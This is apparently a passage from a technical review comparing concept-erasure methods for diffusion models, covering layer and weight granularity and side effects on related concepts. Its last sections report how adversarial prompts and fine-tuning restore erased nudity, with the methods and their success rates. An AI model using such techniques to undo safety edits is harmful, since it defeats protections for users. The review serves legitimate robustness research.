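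Even within cross-attention, CAD's test doesn't match UCE exactly, because it appears to cover the query and output matrices as well, which UCE leaves unchanged. The strength of CAD's edit is also uncertain. Each row of a key or value matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 weights, so CAD's limit of 0.1% per row is less than one weight. Depending on how the software rounds, CAD might delete one weight in every row or none.

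### Retraining reverses the order of the layers

CAD's ranking of layers applies only to deletion. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove Van Gogh's style. Each training pair has a picture in his style and a realistic version of the same scene. The network learns to denoise the first picture towards the second, both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps its predictions for the realistic images close to the original model's.

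They kept the loss the same and varied only which weights could change. The table gives FID and the CLIP score on 30,000 COCO prompts:

| Weights that could change | Number | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 million | 21.1 | 26.1 |
| All cross-attention matrices | 44.0 million | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| All self-attention matrices | 49.6 million | 14.2 | 26.6 |
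| All attention matrices | 93.5 million | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 million | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 million | 14.4 | 26.5 |

Training the smallest set of weights gave the worst FID, while training nearly the entire U-Net barely changed FID. The keys and values were probably a poor choice of weights to train with this loss. With an empty prompt, they receive the same text vectors for every picture, so they can do little to treat a Van Gogh differently from a photograph. Changing how they process the empty prompt also affects every image, because classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction at each step.

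*Sculpting Memory* found the opposite. Training throughout the U-Net ruined its images, and restricting training to cross-attention avoided this. The two methods use different losses and targets. When Xiang and colleagues trained all the attention matrices without the preservation part of their loss, FID worsened from 14.7 to 22.0. The best layers to edit therefore depend on how the edit changes them, and the number of weights edited is a poor predictor of the damage.

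Their tests on nudity include UCE and SalUn. A vision-language model found no explicit nudity in either edited model's images for standard prompts. UCE scored better on both image quality and prompt match, with an FID of 14.3 and a CLIP score of 26.4, compared with 31.1 and 23.7 for SalUn. This doesn't necessarily mean that editing whole matrices works better than editing selected weights, because the edits also differ in size. SalUn's usual mask lets about 430 million weights change, more than 20 times as many as UCE rewrites.

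### SPACE: zeroing most of a matrix

UCE and SPACE, the method from *Empty Space*, edit the same matrices. Novello and Tonello noticed that UCE often fails to remove styles and nudity from SDXL, and they attribute this to the way it spreads tiny changes over 340 million weights. SPACE adds a penalty on the size of every weight to UCE's loss $\mathcal{L}(W)$:

$$\min_W\ \mathcal{L}(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

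This is called an L1 penalty. It has a sharp corner at zero, so the minimum no longer has a simple formula like UCE's. SPACE instead alternates between two steps, usually 1,000 times. It moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces $\mathcal{L}$, and then pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w|-\alpha,\,0)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.02 and a weight of −0.008 becomes zero. The procedure also carries over some momentum between rounds to save time. It needs no passes through the U-Net, and the edit takes less than two minutes.

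Novello and Tonello used it to remove Van Gogh's style from SDXL, and measured how often CLIP still recognised him and other artists:

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 100% | 74% |

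SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than UCE did, but it removed even more of Picasso's, which was not a target. Concept Ablation, which retrains the model, came within four points of SPACE on Van Gogh and did much less damage to Picasso and Warhol, so stronger removal does not fully explain the damage SPACE did. SPACE did better when erasing both Van Gogh and Monet, reducing them to 68% and 74% while Picasso stayed at 92%.

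### A sparse matrix is not a sparse edit

SPACE might seem to be a weight-level version of UCE, but its penalty applies to the weights themselves and not to how much they change. Take a weight with original value $w_0$ that makes no difference to the target or to any protected concept. SPACE's remaining terms for it are

$$(w-w_0)^2+\lambda|w|$$

because Novello and Tonello set the strength of UCE's stay-close term to 1. The minimum lies where the weight has moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or at zero if it started closer than that. They used $\lambda=0.0225$ for styles, so every such weight would shrink by about 0.011, and any weight smaller than that would vanish. This would happen even with no concept to erase.

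A penalty on the change, $\lambda|w-w_0|$, would have left the same weight unchanged. SPACE thus changes nearly every weight to produce its sparse matrix. Because of the zeros, the edited matrices take up only 188 MB, compared with 630 MB after UCE.

When Novello and Tonello ran SPACE without its penalty ($\lambda=0$), the images looked much like UCE's, so repeating the calculation wasn't enough to remove the style. When they instead strengthened UCE's removal term, the images stopped matching their prompts before Van Gogh's style was cleanly removed. Most of SPACE's improvement over UCE therefore comes from the penalty.

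These controls don't show whether the penalty affects Van Gogh's style in particular. Shrinking SDXL's cross-attention matrices may weaken many artistic styles, after which only the protected ones recover. One of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. When Novello and Tonello stopped as soon as the matrices became sparse, the protected styles of Monet and Dalí had also degraded, and further rounds restored them. Running SPACE with no targets would settle the question. If Van Gogh's style still faded, much of its removal would be a side effect of pruning.

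The nudity results have similar problems. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, NudeNet flagged 67% of the unedited model's images on the I2P nudity prompts, 39% after UCE, 21% after SPACE and 3% after SPACE with a stronger penalty. The comparison doesn't include the effects of these edits on other images. In SDXL, the number of images with nudity fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE, but SPACE redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE targeted "nudity". Novello and Tonello say UCE did worse with SPACE's wording, so they gave each method wording that suited it. This is reasonable for choosing a tool, but it mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the penalty.

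Their experiment on Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SDXL, comes closest to the full curves that a fair comparison needs. KID measures the change in images from prompts without nudity:

| Edit | Images with nudity | KID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | – |
| UCE | 55 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.025$ | 48 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.028$ | 51 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.03$ | 30 | 0.006 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.032$ | 29 | 0.007 |
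| SPACE, $\lambda=0.04$ | 19 | 0.011 |

At the same KID as UCE, SPACE left 48 or 51 images with nudity, compared with 55 for UCE. SPACE had a bigger advantage on explicit content at that KID, with 10 to 13 detections of female breasts compared with 30 for UCE. SPACE's much larger reductions in nudity came with larger changes to ordinary images. UCE has only one point on this graph, so the graph doesn't show how it would compare at higher strengths.

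Novello and Tonello add that objects and celebrities often don't need the penalty. They suggest these concepts affect a small part of the picture, while a style or nudity depends on many features.

### A few layers against all of them, and neurons against layers

Basu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of layers more directly by applying LocoEdit's equation to all the cross-attention layers and, separately, to only the few that LocoGen had selected. For objects and facts, editing every layer sometimes produced the wrong image where editing only the selected layers succeeded. Because both edits used the same operation, this is a better test of location than the comparison of UCE with CAD. However, the paper supports the finding with example images and no scores. Editing all the layers is also a stronger edit overall, so a weaker version might have worked as well as the selective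 one.

In the same paper, Basu and colleagues tested whether an editor could switch off only some neurons inside the selected layers. For each artist, they wrote between eight and eleven prompts with the artist's name and made copies without it. They passed the text vectors through a key or value matrix and compared each neuron's output for the two sets of prompts. They ranked the neurons by the size of this difference relative to each neuron's normal variation, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 while the model generated images.

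Switching off neurons made the images match the artist's style less closely across six artists. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but made the images worse, which the researchers attribute to neurons that carry information about other things. Even 100 neurons are less than 8% of the layer's 1,280, so a fairly small part of a layer can visibly affect style.

Basu and colleagues plotted these scores next to the scores from replacing the prompt in whole layers. This doesn't compare two ways of editing a model, because replacing the prompt changes no weights and affects only the image being generated, whereas a permanent edit to the neurons would affect every later image. The neurons also had an advantage, because they were selected and tested with nearly the same prompts. The paper doesn't report how the neuron edits affected other artists, so it can't show whether neurons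 are more precise than layers.

### What each comparison leaves uncontrolled

Every one of these comparisons varies something besides the size of the unit:

| Comparison | Layers | Operation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE and CAD | Cross-attention or feed-forward | Recomputing or zeroing | One setting each |
| UCE and SalUn | Cross-attention or the whole U-Net | Recomputing or retraining | One setting each |
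| UCE and SPACE | Same | Recomputing, with or without shrinking all weights | Several for SPACE, mostly one for UCE |
| *VisualErase* on different sets of weights | Different | Same | Same training, different removal |
| LocoEdit on few or all layers | Different number | Same | Stronger with all layers |
| Neurons and whole layers | Same | Zeroing or replacing the prompt | Different |

The same problem weakens broader conclusions. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe ESD as editing the whole model, UCE as editing cross-attention and ConceptPrune as editing feed-forward neurons. They argue that locating concepts by layer or neuron is too coarse, because existing methods often degrade image quality. They may be right, but these methods also differ in how they find new weights and how much they change them, and either difference could also cause the damage.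 Mansi and colleagues' comparison of TRuST with SalUn has the same weakness.

Two edits can differ in strength even when the number or size of their changes is the same. *HOSE* (2026) reports that disturbing an early cross-attention layer of a U-Net changed the final latent more than disturbing a late one by the same amount, and that disturbing the last four layers had almost no effect. Editing 1,000 weights near the start of the network can therefore have a much larger effect than editing 1,000 near the end.

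*Sculpting Memory* varied only the share of weights it froze, which comes close to isolating the effect of an edit's size. But even its smallest edit could change a fifth of the weights in the chosen layers, while CAD changes about a thousandth.

### An experiment that would isolate granularity

UCE's equation could provide a cleaner test with only a small modification. Let $\Delta=W-W_0$ be the change to a matrix. An editor could keep UCE's removal and preservation terms and vary only the penalty on that change:

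$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_i\lVert (W_0+\Delta)c_i-W_0a_i\rVert^2+\mu\sum_j\lVert\Delta p_j\rVert^2+\lambda R(\Delta)$$

| Unit | Penalty $R(\Delta)$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | $\sum_{r,s}\Delta_{rs}^2$ | Spreads small changes over the matrix |
| Neuron | $\sum_r\sqrt{\sum_s\Delta_{rs}^2}$ | Changes some rows and leaves the others alone |
| Single weight | $\sum_{r,s}\lvert\Delta_{rs}\rvert$ | Changes some weights and leaves the others alone |

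The first version is UCE. The last is SPACE with its penalty applied to the change in the weights, $\Delta$, instead of the weights themselves, $W$. SPACE's procedure could solve this version by shrinking $\Delta$ instead of $W$. All three versions would edit the same matrices, use the same targets, anchors and protected concepts, and calculate new values in the same way.

Researchers would need to test each version at several values of $\lambda$ to compare side effects at equal levels of removal. The test concepts should include close relatives of the target that aren't on the protected list. A control that restricts the same equation to randomly chosen rows or weights would show whether the selection matters. Repeating the experiment in the second feed-forward matrices, with recorded activations in place of text vectors, would show whether the answer depends on the layer.

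With ten targets, three units, five strengths and two kinds of layer, this comparison would take 300 edited models, a third of the number in the *I-CARE* demonstration. If editing single weights preserved more at every level of removal in both kinds of layer, the small size of the unit would itself be an advantage. If the three curves coincided within each kind of layer, the differences between published methods would have to come from where and how they edit.

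## Why do small edits still damage other concepts?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a few weights carry each concept, and that deleting them should therefore leave other concepts alone. Basu and colleagues had earlier concluded from causal tracing that many parts of the U-Net carry each concept. Both claims can be true, because deleting a few weights may be enough to break a concept even if those weights don't contain it.

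### How one weight can switch off a concept

Suppose, as a much simplified example, that the strength of Van Gogh's style in an image is

$$s = g\sum_{k=1}^{1000} w_k x_k$$

The thousand weights $w_k$ store details of brushwork and colour, the $x_k$ are inputs from the rest of the network, and the single weight $g$ carries the signal that the prompt specifies Van Gogh's style. Setting $g$ to zero removes the style completely, but the weights $w_k$ still contain everything the model needs to produce it.

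An editor who used CAD on this model would delete $g$, because its score is $s$ and each of the other weights scores $s/1000$ if they contribute equally. Causal tracing could still restore the style from many places, because it copies parts of an unfinished picture.

The example also suggests that side effects depend on what else uses the deleted weight. If $g$ passes on requests for other painters too, deleting it removes their styles along with Van Gogh's. The number of deleted weights may therefore be a poor predictor of the damage.

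The results for the ten ImageNette objects fit this. Nguyen and colleagues used the same limit on deletions for every object, but the loss of accuracy on the other nine classes ranged from 3 points after removing golf balls to 14 after removing garbage trucks. Removing gas pumps or chain saws caused the next largest losses, about 10 points each. These three objects are all machines, so they may share more weights with one another than golf balls share with any of the other objects. This is only a guess, because the published averages don't show which classes lost accuracy.

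### Switching off the weights selected for Van Gogh and for "dog"

Mansi and colleagues tested whether the units that TRuST selects are solely responsible for a concept. They set those units' activations to zero, without retraining, and looked at the resulting images.

TRuST selected 23 units for Van Gogh. Switching them off removed his style but also harmed unrelated images, such as one of a realistic man. TRuST selected 14 units for "dog", but the model still drew dogs without them. To explain these results, Mansi and colleagues argue that the 23 Van Gogh units also carry information about other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network.

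Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is sample images, and each result has another possible cause. Switching off any 23 units in the cross-attention layers might harm a portrait, so the test needs a control with randomly chosen units. For "dog", TRuST may have picked the wrong units to switch off. It selects by gradient alone, so it can pick a weight already so close to zero that switching it off changes almost nothing. CAD's score avoids this problem.

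Deletion can work on at least one breed of dog. CAD lowered ResNet50's accuracy on English springers from 94% to 1.4%, though it deleted far more than 14 weights, and the edited model may still have drawn other breeds. The failure with 14 units therefore doesn't prove that "dog" is spread too widely for deletion to remove.

Retraining the selected units removed dogs, but without a preservation loss it also damaged cats, though not unrelated subjects. In the Van Gogh test, by contrast, switching units off harmed a picture with no obvious connection to him. The two tests differed in both target and operation, so the operation may not fully explain the different damage.

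Removing a concept may also damage others that often appear with it in the training images. For example, removing Van Gogh's style also weakened the flowers and trees he often painted. However, every prompt in that test included his style. The model may have drawn worse flowers only when the prompt contained his name, in which case a plain photograph of a rose would be unaffected.

### Rembrandt and Caravaggio

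Nguyen and colleagues found that removing either Rembrandt's or Caravaggio's style could affect the other. They suggest that the model hasn't fully separated the two styles and that some weights serve several concepts. Both artists painted figures lit strongly against dark backgrounds, so it would make sense for their styles to share weights.

CAD changed the other artists' pictures by an LPIPS of 0.152 when it removed Rembrandt's style and 0.138 when it removed Caravaggio's, compared with 0.056 for Andy Warhol's. Part of the difference arises because the Rembrandt edit was the strongest of the five, changing his own pictures by 0.320. Caravaggio is a clearer case because removing his style changed the other artists' pictures more than half as much as his own, compared with about a quarter for Warhol.

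ESD, which retrains whole layers, also did the most damage to other artists when it removed Rembrandt and Caravaggio. UCE didn't show this pattern, but its list of concepts to protect included the other four artists. The overlap between Rembrandt and Caravaggio therefore seems to be a property of the model, and an edit has to work around it whether it changes whole layers or individual parameters.

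### Closeness in the text embedding

A competing explanation is that damage depends on how close a concept's text vector is to the target's, whichever weights the editor changes. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing the style "Abstractionism" and measuring how well the model could still produce other styles. The closer a style's text vector was to that of "Abstractionism", the lower the model's accuracy on it. The keys and values of closer concepts also changed more.

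They explain this by pointing out that a matrix sends nearby text vectors to nearby outputs. Applying the same reasoning to the change in the matrix gives a minimum amount of damage. Let $\Delta$ be the change to a key or value matrix, $c$ the target's text vector and $n$ a neighbour's. Then

$$\lVert \Delta n\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \Delta c\rVert - \lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert n-c\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the most that $\Delta$ can stretch a vector of length 1. Suppose the edit moves the target's output by 1, the two text vectors are 0.2 apart, and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is 1. The neighbour's output must then move by at least 0.8. This holds whether the editor changed one weight or a million, because the number of changed weights doesn't appear in the formula.

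An editor can still leave the neighbour exactly where it was, but only if $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is at least 5. Such an edit moves some direction at least five times as much as it moves the target, and any concept that lies mainly in that direction will change drastically. Protecting a close neighbour can therefore shift the damage to an unprotected concept, as it did to the anchor in the worked example for UCE.

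Deleting single weights can also damage concepts far from the target, as in the 2 × 2 example from the comparison of CAD with UCE. A deletion harms anything that relies on the same input, which could explain the damaged picture of the realistic man.

The correlation that Lee and colleagues found is weak evidence on its own because it covers only one style removed from a model fine-tuned on *UnlearnCanvas*. Their gradient projection provides stronger evidence that changes to the keys and values of related concepts cause the damage. It blocks those changes, and it protected the concepts better than any other single remedy they tried. However, when the targets were objects, it was slightly worse than selective fine-tuning or merging at preserving styles.

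Selective fine-tuning tries to make edits more precise by changing fewer weights. It still protected related concepts less well than unrelated ones, so changing fewer weights evidently didn't separate closely related concepts.

Lee and colleagues also mixed the weights of the original and edited models in different proportions. For many concepts, the images looked the same over a wide range of mixtures, and then the target suddenly disappeared. If neighbouring concepts behave the same way, one whose keys and values have moved part of the way might look undamaged until another small edit removes it. That would help explain why a model can seem fine after one removal but fail after several.

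### Dog breeds and flowers

Shi and colleagues tested closely related concepts more thoroughly by removing dog breeds and flower species from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the methods they compared, GLoCE, is designed to be precise. It adds a small component to the network that switches on only for the target and changes only the region of the image where the target appears. They found that it still weakened other breeds, a problem they call the neighbour gap.

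The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the right breed, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100:

| Method | Bluetick removed: bluetick | Bluetick removed: other breeds | Ten breeds removed: those ten | Ten breeds removed: other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 12 | 67 | 25 | 36 |
| ESD-u | 4 | 48 | 19 | 27 |
| UCE | 0 | 57 | 4 | 10 |
| RECE | 0 | 73 | 2 | 20 |
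| GLoCE | 28 | 74 | 78 | 78 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 0 | 76 | 27 | 92 |

Every method lost about a quarter or more of the other breeds after removing a single one. When UCE was used to remove ten breeds, it removed nearly all of them, but the model could hardly draw any other breed either. Results for flowers were similar. UCE kept 62% of the other species after removing alpine sea holly and 23% after removing ten species.

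The damage clearly depends on how the editor changes the matrices, as well as on how close the concepts are. UCE and RECE edit the same matrices, and the bluetick is equally close to other breeds in both tests, yet RECE kept 73% of those breeds and UCE kept 57%. The comparison doesn't include any method that deletes or retrains selected weights, so it can't show whether those methods would do better or worse on dogs.

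Shi and colleagues' own method looks for neighbours among the titles of Wikipedia articles, using text vectors first and then CLIP's measure of visual similarity. It multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$P = (I-\beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

Here $P_F$ picks out the directions that the target uses, $P_N$ those that its neighbours use, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first part weakens the target's directions, and the second restores some of what the neighbours share with the target. While the model generates an image, the method also searches for regions where the target persists and erases it there.

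This method kept more of the other breeds than any competing method, but it still lost 24% of them after removing the bluetick. Its 92% score for ten breeds overstates its performance, because the classifier still recognised the removed breeds in 27% of images. RECE removed those breeds almost completely, so its edits were much stronger.

### Words that are close, and pictures that are close

The names of two dog breeds have similar vectors in the text encoder, and the breeds also look similar, so tests on breeds can't show which similarity matters. The answer affects which layer to edit. Key and value matrices act directly on the text vectors, so similarity between words should matter there. Feed-forward layers act on activations at each position in the image. The inequality above also applies to their matrices, with activations in place of text vectors. An edit then damages two concepts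 together if they produce similar activations, even if their names are unrelated.

CAD's damage to Rembrandt and Caravaggio is probably of this second kind, because CAD works best in feed-forward layers. Protecting the text vector for "Caravaggio" in the key and value matrices would not prevent it.

Pairs of concepts that are similar in name or appearance, but not both, could separate the two explanations. The bird and the machine called a crane share a word but look nothing alike. Two unrelated people may look alike, but their names can be far apart in the text encoder. The *I-CARE* experiments measured how removing each of 100 people affected each of the others. Comparing those results with name similarity and, separately, with face similarity would show which predicts damage better.

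### Does finding a concept show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a version of the assumption that editing a model where a concept is located does the least damage. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They took 652 facts that the model could state correctly, such as the country that Paris is in, and used causal tracing to find the layers that carried each fact. Then they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single feed-forward matrix, and tried this in nine different layers.

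Tracing which layers carried a fact did little to predict where ROME could edit it successfully. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

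These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The high success rate also means that ROME could change a fact by editing layers that didn't seem to carry it. One possible reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough signal added in one layer can override what the others contribute.

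Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most useful for the kind designed to resemble it, which had to make the model correctly answer a prompt scrambled with noise. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

Diffusion models provide mixed evidence on whether localisation is a good guide to where to edit. In the text encoder it was, since Diff-QuickFix worked only in the layer that Basu and colleagues had identified by tracing. It may have failed in later layers because of the residual connections. By the second layer, these already carry the signal for "Van Gogh", which can therefore bypass the edited matrix.

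In the U-Net, the same researchers' tracing suggested that cross-attention layers mattered little for styles and objects. Yet UCE, one of the most widely used methods, removes both by editing only those layers, so someone choosing layers based on the tracing results would have avoided ones where editing works.

The difference probably comes from bottlenecks. The target's name has to pass through the start of the text encoder, so the first layer stands out in both tracing and editing. In the U-Net, tracing restores parts of a picture, while UCE changes what the prompt contributes. LocoGen also changes the prompt's contribution, so its results are more relevant to UCE. Localisation seems most useful when the test intervenes on the model in the same way as the planned edit.

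Many localisation studies support their findings by editing the selected layer or neurons and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one. The objection also applies to CAD's successful deletions. Diff-QuickFix has better support because Basu and colleagues also tested the layers that tracing had ruled out.

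### Memorised images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when prompted with its caption. *Finding NeMo* (2024) introduced a method to prevent this by switching off a few neurons. The method looks for neurons in the cross-attention value matrices that respond unusually strongly to the caption, tests each one's effect on copying, and sets all their weights to zero. Chavhan and colleagues tried a similar approach, using the Wanda score in the second feed-forward matrices.

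Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, showed that both methods hide the images instead of removing them. Hintersdorf had also led the work on NeMo. After each edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers adjusted the caption's text vectors step by step to bring the image back, and counted how many images the model could still copy:

| Model | With the original caption | With adjusted text vectors |
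|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The adjustment was also tested on training images that the model hadn't memorised, to check whether it could force the model to draw any picture. It recovered almost none of them within the same 50 steps, and recovering an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

The result resembles the example with the single weight $g$. Pruning stopped the caption from producing the image, but other text vectors still produced it. These vectors are spread throughout the text space. For one memorised image, searches from 100 random starting points all found vectors that reproduced it.

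They also reran the selection procedures for each of the 100 vectors to see whether different vectors led to the same weights. They measured how much the resulting lists overlapped, where 1 means identical lists. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers, about the same as for captions of different images. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers counted two empty lists as a perfect match.

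Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't memorise images in a small set of weights. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. NeMo and Wanda select weights in different places, but they search different matrices, so they could never choose the same weights. An average overlap of 0.6 is also consistent with a core of weights being selected every time. More convincingly, repeating NeMo's selection with newly found vectors and pruning more weights each time still didn't remove the memorised images. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% did remove them, but badly damaged the model's other images.

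Retraining the whole model worked much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained it to produce similar but not identical pictures from the adjusted vectors. The same search then recovered only 2% of the memorised images, and FID on ordinary prompts improved from 14.44 to 13.61. This suggests that changing every weight can do less damage than deleting a tenth of the weights in selected matrices. However, the methods differ in more than the number of weights changed, because only the retraining used the adjusted vectors. A fairer test would apply the same training only to the weights that NeMo or Wanda selected.

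Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing a memorised image and removing a concept need different methods. A model that can no longer copy a particular photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars. Still, if many routes through the network can produce a single photograph, probably at least as many can produce a broad concept such as nudity. CAD used one prompt, "naked", to choose which weights to delete for nudity. Repeating the selection with differently worded prompts and comparing the selected weights would show whether the deleted weights belong to the concept or only to that word.

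## Do the edits survive adversarial prompts and further training?

Kowalczuk and colleagues found that pruned models could still reproduce memorised images when given different text vectors. Erased concepts can return in the same way, so researchers test edited models with adversarial prompts and sometimes with further training.

### Fixed and fitted prompts

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts for which a detector finds the erased concept in the edited model's image. A robust edit has a low rate.

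Some tests, such as MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, use a fixed set of prompts developed without access to the edited model. Others, such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, use the edited model's weights to fit prompts to it. Fitted prompts are the more relevant test for a model that anyone can download, since an attacker has the weights too.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on models with nudity erased. For the fixed prompts they report how far the number of NudeNet detections fell compared with the unedited model, and for the fitted prompts the attack success rate:

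| Method | MMA-Diffusion: fall in detections | Ring-A-Bell: fall in detections | P4D: success rate | UnlearnDiffAtk: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 50.0% | 84.5% | 83% | 84% |
| RECE | 75.2% | 99.0% | 63% | 68% |
| ESD | 85.6% | 77.1% | 69% | 76% |
| ConceptPrune | 95.0% | 80.0% | 76% | 78% |
| CAD | 96.8% | 98.8% | 69% | 68% |

CAD did very well on the fixed prompts, reducing nudity detections on MMA-Diffusion from 1,941 to 62, while UCE left 971. However, about two thirds of the fitted prompts still made the CAD-edited model produce nudity, and RECE, which rewrites whole matrices, resisted these prompts at least as well as CAD.

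The fitted prompts recovered nudity so easily that the deleted weights cannot have contained everything the model needs to draw it. This is evidence against the hypothesis that a small number of weights carry a concept, although the researchers take these results as further support for it.

CAD had no consistent advantage on objects either. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against CAD in 48% of cases for churches, 56% for parachutes and 22% for tench, compared with 60%, 48% and 20% against UCE.

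### Two sets of results for ConceptPrune

Chavhan and colleagues had reported much better results for ConceptPrune than Nguyen and colleagues got when they reran it. Both groups used UnlearnDiffAtk, and both also tested UCE and ESD:

| Concept | ConceptPrune, Chavhan and colleagues | ConceptPrune, Nguyen and colleagues | UCE, Chavhan and colleagues | UCE, Nguyen and colleagues | ESD, both groups |
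|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 65% | 78% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Church | 22% | 76% | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Parachute | 34% | 92% | 43% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench | 10% | 34% | 22% | 20% | 36% |

The results for UCE differ by less than ten points and those for ESD are identical, so the gap for ConceptPrune, which reaches 58 points for parachutes, probably comes from differences in the edits rather than in the attack. Nguyen and colleagues had to guess a threshold and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5. Their version still drew recognisable parachutes for 30% of ordinary prompts, which made it easier to attack.

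The two versions of ConceptPrune gave more similar results for nudity. Chavhan and colleagues found that images with nudity fell by 95.6% on MMA-Diffusion and 85.2% on Ring-A-Bell, close to the drops in detections in the rerun. But even in their results, fitted prompts succeeded 65% of the time.

ConceptPrune did best on artistic style. After Chavhan and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, a classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 2% of the images generated from adversarial prompts, compared with 32% for ESD and 94% for UCE. It ranked him in the top three for 24% of ConceptPrune's images.

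### TRuST's very low scores

Mansi and colleagues report far lower attack success rates for TRuST, which retrains selected weights in the cross-attention layers. With the CIP loss, adversarial prompts fitted using P4D restored nudity in 0.27% of cases, and those fitted using UnlearnDiffAtk did so in 1.18%. The unedited model's rates were 98.9% and 79.7%, respectively.

These figures aren't directly comparable with CAD's 68%, because the same attack can give very different results in different papers. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against UCE is 43% in Mansi and colleagues' tests, 84% in Nguyen and colleagues', 86% in *Erased but Recoverable* and 93% in Chavhan and colleagues'. Differences in settings and detectors could explain this range, but probably not the whole gap between TRuST and the other methods, because in Mansi and colleagues' comparison UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded at least 17% of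 the time against every method except TRuST.

TRuST stands out less on P4D. Mansi and colleagues write that it beat the strongest competitor by 14 percentage points, but in their table SalUn's rate is 1.3%, only about one point higher than TRuST's. SalUn's rate on UnlearnDiffAtk was 32%, so a model can withstand one kind of fitted prompt and fail against another.

TRuST also did worse on one fixed prompt set, MMA-Diffusion, than on either fitted test, with 6.2% of attacks succeeding. The fitted tests evidently didn't find the model's weakest points. An attacker who can fit prompts to the model can also use fixed ones, so the true risk from a determined attacker is probably higher than 1.18%.

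A second experiment in the same paper supports this. Mansi and colleagues tested whether storing the weights at lower numerical precision would undo the edit. Lower precision made little difference, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 4.9% even at full precision, four times the rate in the main comparison. They don't explain the gap, which may come from a separate training run. If so, a single run is a poor guide to how robust the method is.

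### Thirty steps of retraining

Besides writing adversarial prompts, anyone who downloads a model can change its weights. Mansi and colleagues trained a TRuST-edited model on nudity for 30 steps. The share of images from I2P prompts that a detector flagged rose from 0.27% to 0.38%, a recovery they call negligible.

A 30-step test shows only that the concept doesn't return almost immediately. TRuST needed 60 to 100 steps to remove nudity, so the attacker had at most half as many steps as the editor. The researchers also didn't run this test on any other edited model, so we can't tell whether TRuST resisted the training or whether 30 steps would have been too few to undo any edit. Tests at several lengths, continued until the concept returned, would be much more informative.

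### When ordinary fine-tuning undoes an edit

Users often fine-tune a model for harmless reasons, such as teaching it a new style. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, studied how this affects earlier edits. They used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on 1,220 anime images. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

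People then judged the images from 50 unsafe I2P prompts. The model's built-in filter blocked some images, which came out black:

| Stage | Never edited: unsafe / blocked | Edited with UCE: unsafe / blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10 / 8 | 2 / 7 |
| After full fine-tuning | 8 / 10 | 8 / 0 |
| After LoRA | 14 / 4 | 11 / 4 |
| After DoRA | 6 / 10 | 5 / 0 |

Judging by the visible images alone, fine-tuning nearly erased the benefit of the edit. After full fine-tuning, the edited model produced as many unsafe images as the unedited model.

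He et al. treat the drop in blocked images as a further loss of safety, but the filter may have blocked fewer images because fewer were explicit. If we count every blocked image as unsafe, the edited model goes from 9 unsafe images to 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, while the unedited model stays between 16 and 18. On that count, only LoRA undid most of the edit. Repeating the test with the filter off would show how many images were actually explicit.

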